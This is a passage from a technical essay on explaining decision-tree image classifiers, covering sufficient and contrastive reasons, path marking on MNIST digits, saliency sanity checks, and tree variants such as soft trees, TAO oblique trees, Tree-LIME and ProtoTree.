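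A heat map adds shading to the relevant features. Audemard and colleagues define the importance of a feature as its share of the sufficient reasons:

$$\text{Imp}(i) = \frac{\text{number of sufficient reasons that contain } i}{\text{number of sufficient reasons}} .$$

For the all-on image, pixel 4 has an importance of 1 and the other three have 1/2 each. Shapley values give pixel 1 more credit than pixels 2 and 3. The importance is the same for pixels 1, 2 and 3 because it only counts reasons, and does not account for pixel 1 doing alone what pixels 2 and 3 can only do together.

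To calculate these shares for a digit, the software has to count millions of reasons without listing them. Audemard and colleagues translated the tree into a logical formula with one solution for each sufficient reason, and used a program that counts solutions. The median time was under a second for 87 of their 90 datasets. On the other three, including Adult, the program exceeded its 100-second limit for some inputs. One digit they show has 19,115,685 reasons, 6 necessary tests and 94 relevant ones. Its heat map uses the same blue and red as their other pictures, with stronger colors for tests that occur in more reasons.

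The heat map summarizes well which pixels matter, but it doesn't show which combinations of them fix the prediction. Necessary pixels usually don't fix it by themselves. For example, with only pixel 4 on, the class could still be "no". The pixels with the strongest colors may not form a sufficient reason either. Showing only pixels with an importance above 1/2 would again leave just pixel 4. All the relevant pixels together do fix the prediction, but for a typical digit that means about 90 tests, several times as many as in any single reason.

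A formula can preserve the combinations. Darwiche calls it the complete reason, and for the all-on image it is "pixel 4 is on, and either pixel 1 is on or pixels 2 and 3 both are". Darwiche and Ji show how to build it directly from a tree, starting at the leaves. A leaf counts as true if it has the predicted class and as false otherwise. At a node that tests pixel $i$, the formula is

$$R_{\text{node}} = R_{\text{taken}} \wedge \big(R_{\text{other}} \vee p_i\big),$$

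where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", $p_i$ stands for the image's own value at pixel $i$, and "taken" is the branch that fits this value. In words, the branch that the image takes has to lead to the predicted class, and the other branch has to do so too unless pixel $i$ keeps its value. In the smaller 2×2 tree, this gives $p_3$ at the test on pixel 3, $p_2 \wedge p_3$ at pixel 2, $p_1 \vee (p_2 \wedge p_3)$ at pixel 1, and finally $p_4 \wedge \big(p_1 \vee (p_2 \wedge p_3)\big)$ at the root.

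The formula's size grows only in proportion to the tree's, however many sufficient reasons the formula contains. This is a great advantage for software, but for a person, a formula with hundreds of "ands" and "ors" about pixel positions would be no better than the printed list of tests that path marking was meant to replace.

### Accepting a high probability instead of certainty

A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible image, including images that look like random speckle and will never occur. Some marks are there only to rule out such images. If people could describe which images can occur, the software could ignore the rest. Izza and colleagues have a version of their method that accepts rules describing this. Such rules would help with a table, where one could state that age is never negative, but nobody has a short list of rules for what counts as a handwritten digit.

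Another way to get shorter explanations is to tolerate exceptions. In a probabilistic sufficient reason, the fixed pixels only have to produce the same class with a probability of at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr\big(\text{prediction}(x) = c \ \big|\ x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big)\ \ge\ \delta .$$

Each of the other pixels is independently on or off with probability one half. If we fix only pixel 4 of the all-on image, five of the eight possible images are a "yes". That is a probability of 0.625, so one mark is enough for $\delta = 0.6$. Fixing pixels 2 and 4 raises the probability to 0.75, and fixing pixels 1 and 4 raises it to 1.

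But dropping one feature at a time no longer works reliably. Arenas and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features, in which the class is "no" if exactly two are on and "yes" otherwise. Suppose that all three are on and $\delta$ is 5/8. Dropping any one feature leaves two possible inputs, one for each class, so the probability of "yes" falls to 1/2 and the software has to put the feature back. It therefore keeps all three. Yet none of them is needed, because five of the eight possible inputs have the class "yes", which gives a probability of 5/8. The software would reach this result only by dropping all three at once.

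Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a probabilistic reason with nothing left to drop. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. This was the easy problem when reasons had to give full certainty. Finding the smallest probabilistic reason is also hard, for any fixed $\delta$.

Dropping one feature at a time does work if switching a feature on can never change the class from "yes" to "no". The 2×2 tree has this property, but a tree for fours and nines almost certainly doesn't, since ink across the top of a four can turn it into a nine. Both problems are also easy if each part of the tree shares only a few features with the rest. For other trees, Arenas and colleagues encode the problem for a logic solver, which solved practical cases in their experiments.

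For images, the definition is a bigger concern than the computing time. When the unmarked pixels are random, almost every image is speckle, so a probability of 95% is weak evidence of how often real fours with the same marks would get the same class. Counting real test images that match the marks would be more informative, but with 20 marks there may be very few.

### Equivalent trees with different marks

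The two 2×2 trees agree on every image, although their paths differ. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025), by McTavish and colleagues, calls such trees predictively equivalent. The paper proposes a logical representation of trees that separates what a tree predicts from the order in which it checks features.

*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a simple method for checking whether two trees are equivalent. For every pair of paths, one from each tree, that end in different classes, the software checks whether any input could follow both. If no pair has such an input, the trees are equivalent. The larger 2×2 tree has twelve paths and the smaller one has five, so there are at most 60 pairs to check. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the trees.

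Equivalent trees have the same sufficient reasons, because the definition refers only to inputs and predictions. They also have the same necessary features, relevant features and heat map. Ji and Darwiche make this independence from the tree's structure explicit by describing each class with a formula for the inputs that belong to it, whatever form the classifier has.

In practice, though, the marks can still depend on the tree. Software usually starts with the path and drops tests from it, so it can find only those reasons that lie entirely on the path. For the all-off image, the larger tree tests pixels 1 and 2, and neither is redundant. The smaller tree tests only pixel 4. The software would mark pixels 1 and 2 for one tree and pixel 4 for the other, although the trees are equivalent:

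```
larger tree    smaller tree
R R            . .
. .            . R
```

Both sets are sufficient reasons for both trees. To get the same picture from equivalent trees, the software would have to start with all the pixels in the image and try dropping each one in a fixed order. Izza and colleagues advise against using features from elsewhere in the tree. They consider a reason that includes such features correct but of little use to someone who wants to know why this path led to this class.

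We can choose marks that belong to the path or marks that stay the same when only the tree's structure changes. The stability of the second kind matters less when a tree is retrained on new data, because the old and new trees rarely agree on every possible input. If they disagree on any input, their sufficient reasons can differ too.

### Reasons to keep the whole path

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That condition matters because a path is also a record of what the software did, and dropping tests destroys this record. The larger tree reads pixels 2 and 3 when it classifies the all-on image. A picture that marks only pixels 1 and 4 correctly shows what fixes the class, but it is wrong as a list of the pixels the tree read. Park and colleagues make a similar distinction for their shallow trees.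 They limit the number of steps the software carries out, but don't claim that every step is needed.

The path also has practical advantages. Each image has only one, so nobody has to choose among millions, and the software has already computed it by making the prediction. With two colors, the marks of a whole path in a black-and-white image also identify the leaf. Reduced marks don't identify it. For example, four images have pixels 1 and 4 on, and in the larger tree each ends on a different leaf. A developer who wants to find which training examples caused a mistake needs that leaf, and therefore the path.

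In return, a reduced reason applies to more images. The all-on image's path applies only to that image, while the reason with pixels 1 and 4 applies to four images. In black-and-white images, removing a mark doubles the number of images the reason applies to. The reduced marks are therefore better for showing which changes to the image couldn't affect the prediction.

A picture could show both a sufficient reason and the necessary pixels by drawing the whole path in pale colors, one sufficient reason in strong colors, and a frame around each necessary pixel. For the all-on image, pixels 2 and 3 would be pale, pixels 1 and 4 strong, and pixel 4 framed. The frame would mean that pixel 4 is in every sufficient reason, whereas pixel 1 may be strongly colored only because of the order in which the software dropped the other pixels.

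## Checking whether a marked picture explains the prediction

However the software draws the marks, someone still has to judge the picture on two separate qualities. As an explanation of the prediction, it is faithful if it matches how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces a person.

The marks of a path are always faithful in one respect, because they show exactly the pixels the software read. But a person who sees red dots along the strokes of a seven will probably also conclude that the tree recognized the seven by its shape, which the dots don't establish. When Bai and colleagues wrote that their key pixels nearly trace the digit, they were describing how plausible the pictures are.

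An explanation can look convincing without being faithful to the tree, and vice versa. A seven traced by hand in red would look more convincing than any path, but it would have nothing to do with the tree. A red dot in an empty corner looks wrong, but it may be the most useful dot in the picture, because it exposes a test that makes little sense. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that a good explanation should reveal what information the model uses, even if people don't find it intuitive, and that an explanation that makes no sense may point to a fault in the model.

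### Deleting the unmarked pixels

Researchers often test a neural network's heat map by deleting pixels. If the network still gives the same answer after they replace everything outside the highlighted area, that area was enough for the prediction. Chockler and colleagues use this idea to define an explanation as a smallest set of pixels that keeps the classification when other data replace the rest of the image. Their software has to test a candidate set on the network, and the set can fail.

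The pixels marked on a path always pass this test, because the image reaches the same leaf as long as those pixels keep their values. This holds even for a tree that is wrong about every image, so a perfect score isn't evidence that the picture is a good explanation.

The test can still catch programming errors. For example, the software might confuse rows with columns and swap pixels 2 and 3 in the 2×2 image. For the all-off image and the larger tree, it would then mark pixels 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. Switching on the unmarked pixel 2 sends the image to a different leaf, which reveals the mistake. The class at the new leaf is still "no", so the test should compare leaves, not just classes.

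Deleting the marked pixels instead can change the output, but the result is hard to interpret. On a digit, deletion usually means painting pixels black, and many marked pixels are already black. Deletion would not change the all-off image. Chockler and colleagues also argue that a quick drop in a network's confidence during deletion measures the model's quality on that type of image, not the explanation's quality.

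### Comparing the marks with other marks

A check is more useful if the pictures could fail it. Bai and colleagues report no such check for their thirty digits. The simplest checks of this kind need only the existing tree and some other marks for comparison.

One comparison draws the marks from one image's path on another image, such as a seven's marks on a three. The software counts how many marks lie on or right next to the edge of a stroke, and repeats this for many pairs of images. If the marks fit the wrong digits about as well as their own, they lie close to the outline because of where the tree tests pixels in general. Some overlap between paths is unavoidable because they all start at the same root.

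The 2×2 tree does badly on this check. Its sixteen images form 120 pairs, and in 52 of them (43%) both images have the same one-color marks, so swapping the marks would change nothing. With two colors, two images have the same marks only if they reach the same leaf.

Another useful comparison is to mark the same number of pixels at random, chosen from those that the tree tests somewhere. Random marks from the whole image would look worse than the path's marks for a trivial reason. MNIST digits are centered, and a border pixel that is blank in every training image can't help a tree separate those images. In *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2024) calculated which pixels can ever affect the output of a tree that recognizes ones. These pixels lie around the center, and the researchers suggest that the borders could be cropped.

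Such random marks can look surprisingly good. Suppose that the strokes and the pixels next to them cover 60% of the area where the tree tests pixels. With twelve random marks, an average of about seven would be on or beside the digit. The chance of nine or more is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{12-k}\approx 0.23 ,$$

so about seven of thirty random pictures would have at least nine well-placed marks. The 60% is only an assumption, but anyone with the images and the tree could measure the real figure in minutes.

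The hardest comparison is with an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a model or training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output with saliency maps, pictures of the pixels that supposedly matter most to a neural network. For photographs, some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the detected edges. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, in which people see edges on the object, know that the network named the object correctly, and conclude that the edges are why.

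The software could run an edge detector on the image, keep as many edge pixels as the path has marks, and show people both pictures without saying which is which. If people are looking for an outline, a large majority should prefer the edge detector's picture. That would show that resemblance to an outline is a poor reason to trust the tree, since a method that doesn't use the tree produces a better outline. It wouldn't make the path's marks any less faithful.

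### Training a tree on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also proposed a check that requires training a second model. They kept the training images but shuffled the labels, so an image of a seven might have the label "two". They trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of these labels, but it did no better than guessing on new images. They then made saliency maps of the same test images for this network and for a properly trained one. If the two maps look alike, the saliency method can't be explaining what the properly trained network learned about digits.

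Several methods did badly. Guided backpropagation, which traces a network's output back to the pixels while discarding negative influences, still highlighted most of a handwritten zero when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. In the maps from two other methods, the signs of the values changed, but the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. The researchers conclude that an analyst could mistake these maps for real explanations. Simple gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, changed substantially and passed.

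The digit remains visible because some methods multiply, at least approximately, each pixel's brightness by its gradient. The background of an MNIST image has a brightness of zero, so the product there is zero whatever the network has learned, and only pixels in the digit can be highlighted.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that for some methods put through this check, the similarity scores separated the good network from the bad one even though the pictures looked much the same. Only two of the tested methods fully passed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. Researchers still use a version that replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its maps changed greatly after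 this replacement.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to drawing conclusions from standard MNIST images. The digit is the only thing in the picture, so a good network's map should highlight it, and a random network may respond to it too. Both maps could then be right, and their similarity wouldn't count against the method. Yona and Greenfeld discuss the version of the test with random weights, but their objection also matters for the version with shuffled labels.

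Yona and Greenfeld propose changing the task instead. In one experiment, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the incomplete ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network was trained to identify. Guided backpropagation did as well as simple gradients here. They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that the check may be too weak to show which method is better.

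Path marks come directly from the tree, so a tree with different tests will almost certainly produce different marks, and path marking passes the check easily. The check therefore has to test the conclusion that marks near a digit's outline show that the tree has learned to recognize digits. This would involve training a second tree on shuffled labels, marking the same test images with both trees, and asking people who don't know which tree is which to rate how well the marks follow the digit. If both sets of pictures get similar ratings, marks near the outline are not evidence of learning.

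I expect that the pictures would be hard to tell apart.

Even when the labels are meaningless, the software can't split on the border pixels, because they are the same in every training image. It has to test pixels where the digits differ, which lie on and around the strokes. A tree trained on meaningless labels would also produce pictures with more marks. With the stopping rule of Bai and colleagues, the software splits almost every mixed group until at most five images remain. For 60,000 images, this gives roughly 12,000 leaves or more, with an average of at least 13.5 tests on the path to each leaf, compared with at least 11.5 for the real tree. Limiting both trees to the same number of leaves would make the comparison fairer. For a rectified tree, the software also has to shuffle the teacher's soft labels, because otherwise they would still indicate the correct digits.

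The altered tasks of Yona and Greenfeld would also suit trees, because the right answer is known in advance. A tree that detects missing bottom halves should mark pixels in the bottom half. If many of its marks are in the top half, the path contains tests that have little to do with the task. The tasks with added rectangles and circles would be harder to use, because a tree that tests single pixels may not recognize these shapes accurately when their positions are random.

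### Retraining on new data

A picture may also be specific to one tree. To check this, a developer retrains the tree on new data, marks the same images again, and compares the two sets of marks. If they have little in common, the old pictures don't explain how the retrained tree recognizes sevens, and anyone who relied on them has to study the new ones.

Suzuki measured such changes for paths, though on tables instead of images. The simplest of Suzuki's four measures compares the sets of features on the old and new paths:

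$$\delta = \frac{1}{m}\,\big|F_{\text{old}}\,\triangle\,F_{\text{new}}\big| .$$

Here $m$ is the number of features in the data, and $\triangle$ selects the features that appear on only one of the two paths. Replacing the larger 2×2 tree with the smaller one changes no predictions. For the all-on image, pixels 2 and 3 lose their marks, so $\delta$ is 2/4. For the all-off image, the marks move from pixels 1 and 2 to pixel 4, so $\delta$ is 3/4.

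The formula needs adjusting for digit images. If two paths test twelve pixels each and share none, $\delta$ is only 24/784, or about 0.03, which looks like a tiny change. Dividing instead by the number of pixels that appear on at least one path gives 1 for a complete change. The comparison should also tolerate small shifts in position. Neighboring pixels often have similar values, so a retrained tree may test the pixel next to the old one. In a strict count, this would be counted as a different feature, although a person would hardly see the difference.

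A second measure separately compares which features have a lower bound and which have an upper bound. The other two compare the values of the bounds, so they also reflect changes in the thresholds. For each of ten datasets, Suzuki trained an old tree on 500 examples and a new tree on those 500 plus 500 more, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Adding a penalty for changed explanations made the new paths more similar to the old ones on every dataset. A stronger penalty preserved more of the old explanations but reduced the accuracy gained from the new data. Penalizing changes in the values of the bounds worked best overall and also kept the sets of features more similar.

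The largest dataset had 104 features, far fewer than the pixels in a digit image, so these results don't show how stable marked digits would be. Suzuki proposes user studies to find out how much stable explanations help people in practice. Unstable marks would still be faithful to the tree that produced them, but they would be a poor guide to what distinguishes a seven from other digits.

### Asking people to predict the output

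If a marked picture explains a prediction, it should help people work out what the tree does. Researchers can test this by showing participants marked pictures without the predicted class and asking them which class the tree predicted. A control group sees the same pictures without marks.

The test needs many images that the tree misclassifies. The rectified trees classify about 88% of test images correctly, so participants could ignore the marks, name the digit they see, and be right about the tree's output about 88% of the time. If the group with marks does no better than the control group on the misclassified images, the marks don't explain the errors.

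In a second task, participants would predict whether changing a particular pixel changes the output. Marks should help with unmarked pixels, because changing one never changes the output. Marked pixels are harder, because changing one may or may not change it. In the larger 2×2 tree, all four pixels of the all-on image are marked, but only pixel 4 changes the class by itself. A participant who assumes that every marked pixel is decisive would be right about one of the four. If only the sufficient reason, pixels 1 and 4, were marked, the same participant would be right about three and wrong only about pixel 1.

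Slack and colleagues asked participants similar questions about models small enough to work through by hand, but Bai and colleagues did not ask anyone about their marked digits.

### What would have to change

Contrastive explanations answer the question about changes directly. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change can alter the prediction, in the sense that no feature in the set can be left out. The all-on image has three, and they are the same lists from which every sufficient reason has to include a pixel:

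```
all on     change 4    change 1, 2    change 1, 3
# #        # #         . .            . #
# #        # .         # #            . #
YES        NO          NO             NO
```

Unlike the four marks, these sets show that changing one pixel can move the image to the other class. They also show that pixel 1 matters only in combination with another pixel, and that changing pixels 2 and 3 together has no effect.

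A contrastive explanation can include an unmarked pixel. In the smaller tree, the path of the all-on image tests only pixels 4 and 1. Changing pixels 1 and 2 turns the class to "no", because switching off pixel 1 sends the image down a branch that tests pixel 2. At least one changed pixel must be on the original path, since otherwise the image would reach the same leaf, but the others can be anywhere in the tree.

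To find the fewest pixels that would change the prediction for a black-and-white image, the software goes through every leaf with a different class and counts the conditions on its path that the image doesn't meet. The unmet conditions for the leaf with the lowest count give the pixels to change. In a tree for all ten digits, the software could check only the leaves for one chosen digit to answer a question such as "Why a seven and not a one?"

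Arenas and colleagues asked questions like these about trees trained on MNIST. According to the longer version of their paper, they turned each pixel black or white using a brightness threshold of 70 on a scale from 0 to 255, and trained each tree to separate one digit from all the others. The trees in their pictures have 500 leaves. They admit that trees aren't a natural choice for this task, but they wanted many features and explanations that people could look at.

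Their picture of a one shows a sufficient reason with as few pixels as possible, not a whole path. The marked pixels form a slanted white stripe with black pixels around it, and the researchers suggest that the tree has arguably learned to detect such a stripe. The marks are more informative than an outline because they show which pixels must be white and which must be black, and those values are enough to determine the class. But the interpretation still depends on how one picture looks, and a digit can have millions of other sufficient reasons.

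In another example, adding a single white pixel to an image of a three changed its predicted class. That pixel must have been on the image's path, so path marking would have colored it. But it would have been one dot among many, and the picture would not have shown that the prediction depended on it. If the dots had also resembled a three, the prediction would have looked reliable even though one pixel could change it.

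The researchers also asked the opposite question, which is how many pixels in an image of an eight can change at once without changing the class. They found that all of them can, since the tree gave the same class to the eight and to its negative, which swaps black and white. By comparison, at most two pixels of the all-on 2×2 image can change without changing the class.

Arenas and colleagues take this to mean that the tree's prediction is somewhat insensitive to which pixels are black and which are white. People can also read an eight in either form, but the tree can't have classified the two images in the same way. Every pixel has changed, so the images get opposite results at the root's test and end on different leaves, which happen to have the same class. The negative is also unlike the training images, so its class may well be an accident. One example isn't enough to tell, but a developer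 could run the negatives of a thousand eights through the tree and count how many keep their class.

A contrastive explanation can be faithful to the tree but reveal little about handwriting. For example, one stray white pixel may change the tree's output, even though adding a dot to a three doesn't make it a different digit. A developer who wants a more realistic contrast could find the most similar real image with a different prediction and mark the pixels where the two differ.

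### What people look at

Interviews for *EUCA* suggest that people will pay attention to marks on an image, whatever the quality of the marks. The researchers showed 32 participants paper cards with different kinds of explanations. Two of the four tasks, recognizing birds and judging a self-driving car, used images. Some cards showed a tree or a flow chart with highlighted parts of the image. Quite a few participants found the tree or chart structure unhelpful and looked only at the highlights. One of them cared only about the bird's head and belly.

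All participants readily understood cards that showed which features were important, and they chose such a card in 143 of 248 cases. This supports marking an image instead of printing a list of tests. But the bird task highlighted parts that anyone can name, such as the head or belly, and participants might have found a scatter of single pixels much less helpful.

The interviews also show why popularity is weak evidence of a good explanation. The researchers had chosen the highlighted features by hand as placeholders, not necessarily because a model had used them. Participants used highlights to check whether the system's reasons matched their own judgment. This tests whether a picture is plausible, and a picture could easily be plausible without being faithful to the model.

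Some participants also assumed that changing an important feature would change the outcome. Others couldn't tell cards that highlighted important features from cards that highlighted what would have to be different for the outcome to change. A red dot on a path could cause the same confusion. Showing the original and changed images side by side, with the new class under the changed one, would make a contrastive explanation harder to mistake for a path.

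## Changing what the nodes test

A test on a single pixel means little without the pixels around it, however carefully software marks it. Several groups have therefore kept the tree and its path but made the nodes test weighted sums of many pixels, image regions, parts of objects, or named attributes. This usually shortens the paths but makes each test harder to verify.

The 2×2 image shows what a richer test gains and loses. With 1 for a pixel that is on and 0 for one that is off, a single test can replace the whole tree:

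$$2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 3x_4 \ge 5 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{"yes"}.$$

This tree has two leaves and only one path for "yes", which is impossible with single-pixel tests. But path marking would color all four pixels of every image, so the reader has to examine the test itself to find out which pixels mattered. In the all-on image, the sum is 7, which is 2 above the threshold. Switching off pixel 1 lowers the sum by 2, and switching off pixel 2 or 3 lowers it by 1, so the software can free either pixel 1 or both pixels 2 and 3. This gives the same two sufficient reasons as before. The test is still sensitive to position. When the diagonal stroke moves one column to the right, its sum drops from 5 to 1.

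### Soft trees and their filters

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used tests of this kind on handwritten digits. Each inner node has a filter, which is a list with one weight for every pixel. Node $i$ sends an image $x$ to the right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

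where $w_i$ is the filter, $b_i$ is a constant and $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is. If $\beta$ is 1, a total of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a total of 3 gives 95%. The image goes down both branches, with different weights, which is why such trees are called soft. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on its path, and each leaf has a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits.

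These probabilities vary smoothly with the filters, so the software can train all the filters together instead of choosing tests greedily from the root. Frosst and Hinton also added a penalty for nodes that send nearly all images down the same branch, because training tended to stall at such nodes.

A filter has one weight for each pixel of the image, so it can be drawn as an image. In one tree, a node near the leaves only has to separate threes from eights. Its filter highlights the two areas where extra ink would turn a three into an eight. Anyone who knows the digits can check this explanation. The picture should show the filter alone, because multiplying it by the image of a three would hide these two areas, which are blank in a three.

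With eight filters on each path, the tree classified 94.45% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Distillation from a convolutional network with 99.21% accuracy raised this to 96.76%. The single-pixel tree of Bai and colleagues reached 87.55%, and distillation added at most about one point. The filters therefore seem to improve accuracy more than distillation does.

Filters also helped with the board game Connect-4. The soft tree reached 80.60% accuracy with at most 256 leaves, while the ordinary tree of Li and colleagues reached 71.7% with 9,073. The filter at the root separates games with pieces near the edges from games with pieces in the center, which a test on one square can't do. But on the Letter dataset, the soft tree reached only 81.0%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary tree. Letter's inputs are a few designed measurements instead of raw pixels, so weighted sums may help less there.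 The ordinary tree also had more than twice as many leaves.

Frosst and Hinton argue that filters are easier to understand than the hidden layers of a neural network. A network builds features out of other features, and after the first layer or two, people can hardly tell what the features represent. In a soft tree, every filter applies directly to the pixels. This is an advantage, but a path with eight filters still has 6,272 weights. The MNIST tree drawn in the paper has only four filters per path, whereas the accuracy figures are for trees with eight. Filters near the root also have to separate mixed groups of digits, so they are unlikely to be as clear as the one for threes and eights.

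### Several paths at once

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán object that an image in a soft tree follows every path, so all the parameters affect the output and the tree becomes a black box. This is true if the prediction averages all the leaves. A full explanation would then need 255 filters for a tree with eight levels. Frosst and Hinton therefore use only the leaf with the highest path probability, although averaging was slightly more accurate.

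Using one leaf makes the explanation shorter, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose the root sends an image right with probability 0.6, and the next node on that side divides it evenly between two leaves, so each gets 0.30. On the left, the next node sends 90% of the remaining 0.4 to one leaf, which gets 0.36, the highest probability of any leaf. The explanation would show a path that starts with the less likely branch at the root, and a reader couldn't see why that path was chosen without the probabilities of the others. Unlike an ordinary path, it also doesn't guarantee the prediction, because two images can agree on which branch is more likely at every filter on the path and still get different predictions.

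Training by gradient descent doesn't require soft predictions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* uses it to train hard trees with single-feature tests, so each input follows exactly one path. The thesis defends single-feature tests because they divide the data in simple steps and suit tables, where a column often relates directly to the outcome. It acknowledges that tree-based models struggle with images. The approach therefore avoids the problem of several paths, but not the problem of single-pixel tests.

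### Oblique tests with few weights

Sparse oblique trees also use weighted sums, but most of the weights are zero and each image follows one path. Carreira-Perpiñán and colleagues train them with Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), which minimizes

$$E = \sum_{n} L\big(y_n, T(x_n)\big) + \lambda \sum_{i} \lVert w_i \rVert_1 .$$

The first sum measures the tree's errors on the training examples. The second adds up the absolute values of all the weights, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero.

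The software starts with a tree of fixed shape and random weights. It works from the deepest nodes up to the root, and repeats this until the result stops improving. At each node, it keeps the rest of the tree fixed and considers only the training examples that reach that node. It temporarily labels each example with the branch that would give it the better prediction. Finding the node's test is then a two-class problem, which the software solves approximately with logistic regression. A leaf takes the most common class among its examples. If all of a node's weights become zero, the node sends every example the same way, so the software removes it.

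In standard TAO, nodes near the root tend to have many weights, because they receive more examples while the penalty is the same for all nodes. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán multiply each node's penalty by $N_i^{\alpha}$, where $N_i$ is the number of training examples that reach it. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 makes the penalty per example equally strong at every node. This gave their best tree for Fashion-MNIST, which has 12 leaves and an error of 11.7%. The tree has 1,298 nonzero weights, compared with 59,134 parameters in the network layers it replaced, and its error is about one percentage point higher.

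The nodes in this tree test a network's features, so a path no longer identifies pixels directly. The researchers first draw each node's weights as a grid of colored cells, with red for positive, blue for negative and white for zero. They then find each feature's receptive field, the area of the image that can influence it, and add up these areas according to the size of the weights. The resulting map shows where in the image the node's information comes from, but not what pattern the node tests for.

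A short path can also hide a lot of detail. The node that separates sneakers from bags has 32 weights, but an image has to pass three other nodes first, with 122, 143 and 148 weights. The full explanation therefore has four tests and 445 weights. Tests between similar classes need more weights, and the one between coats and shirts has 193.

Hada and colleagues applied the method to photographs from 16 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. The tree had an error of 7.90%, compared with 6.79% for the network, and used 1,366 of the network's 8,192 features. The tree's weights look like random noise when drawn as squares, because the features have no meaningful order.

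They tested the weights by changing the network's features directly. When they kept only the features the tree had selected, the network's predictions hardly changed. They could also make the network assign nearly all images to a chosen class by controlling about 200 features. These results are good evidence that the tree found features that affect the network's predictions, though they don't show what those features represent.

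The hierarchy of a smaller tree, with one leaf per class, seems to follow the backgrounds of the photos. It puts speedboats and container ships near killer whales and coral reefs, but it puts goldfish, which the training photos show in bowls, far from the sea animals. Hada and colleagues warn that the network might therefore misclassify a bald eagle standing on a road. A path labeled only with class names would not reveal this weakness.

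### Regions of one image

Another approach keeps the original classifier and uses a tree only to explain it. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019), in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, adapted LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behavior around one input. Their version, Tree-LIME, divides the image into superpixels, which are connected groups of pixels with similar colors. It makes many copies with random superpixels removed and records the classifier's output for each. CART then grows a regression tree whose tests are of the form "is this superpixel present?" Copies closer to the original count more, with a weight of

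$$\pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original image $x$ and the copy $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.

Marking the path now colors whole regions, such as the shade of a lamp, which are easier to recognize than separate pixels. For an image of a seven, the tree predicts a probability of 1.0 if two particular regions are present. But the path only shows how the explaining tree reached its prediction. The original classifier may have reached its output in a completely different way, so the reader has to trust that the two models agree near this image.

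Shi and colleagues compared the tree with the linear model that LIME normally uses, on four predictions from two images:

| Prediction | Classifier's probability | Error of the linear model | Error of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.0 | 0.0529 | 0.0 |
| Table lamp | 0.4785 | 0.1479 | 0.0476 |
| Studio couch | 0.4203 | 0.2611 | 0.0479 |
| Pillow | 0.0227 | 0.0059 | 0.0036 |

The tree was closer every time, but this is weak evidence because the errors are for the original image, and Tree-LIME deepens its tree until that error is small enough. Measuring the error on new copies of the image with other regions removed would be a fairer test of whether the tree describes the classifier's behavior near that image.

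*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) suggests replacing the explaining tree with one whose soft splits are all trained together. Such a tree may fit the classifier better, but it could bring back the problem of several paths.

### Patches from training images

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, developed ProtoTree, whose nodes test for parts of objects. A convolutional network turns a photo into a 7×7 grid, in which each cell is a list of numbers. Each node has a prototype, which is a list of the same length. The software compares it with all 49 cells and sends the image to the right with probability

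$$p = e^{-\lVert \tilde z^{*} - p_n \rVert},$$

where $p_n$ is the prototype and $\tilde z^{*}$ is the cell closest to it. A perfect match gives a probability of 1.

This test can find a part anywhere in the image. On the 2×2 drawing with the extra column, a prototype of the diagonal stroke would match perfectly before and after the move. But the test does not record the part's position, which would be a disadvantage if position distinguished two classes.

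After training, the software replaces each prototype with the most similar cell from a training photo, so that the node can show the corresponding patch of that photo. The replacement left the accuracy practically unchanged, so the tree can make its predictions with the same prototypes it shows. For example, the path for a scarlet tanager includes the presence of a red chest and a black wing, and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

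ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy on a dataset of 200 bird species, with about 202 prototypes, and 86.6% on a dataset of 196 types of cars. The best of the less interpretable models in the comparison reached 87.5% on birds and 93.8% on cars. Combining five trees raised accuracy on birds to 87.2%, close to the best of those models, but each explanation then has five paths.

ProtoTree is soft during training, so the objection about several paths applies to it too. But Nauta and colleagues found that using only the most probable leaf gave the same prediction as the soft tree for 99.9% of the bird photos. Following the more likely branch at each node gave the same prediction for 98.7%, and accuracy fell only from 82.20% to 82.07%. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán warn that making a soft tree hard lowers accuracy considerably, but that didn't happen here. A reader of the hard version needs to follow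 only one path, which has 8.3 patches on average.

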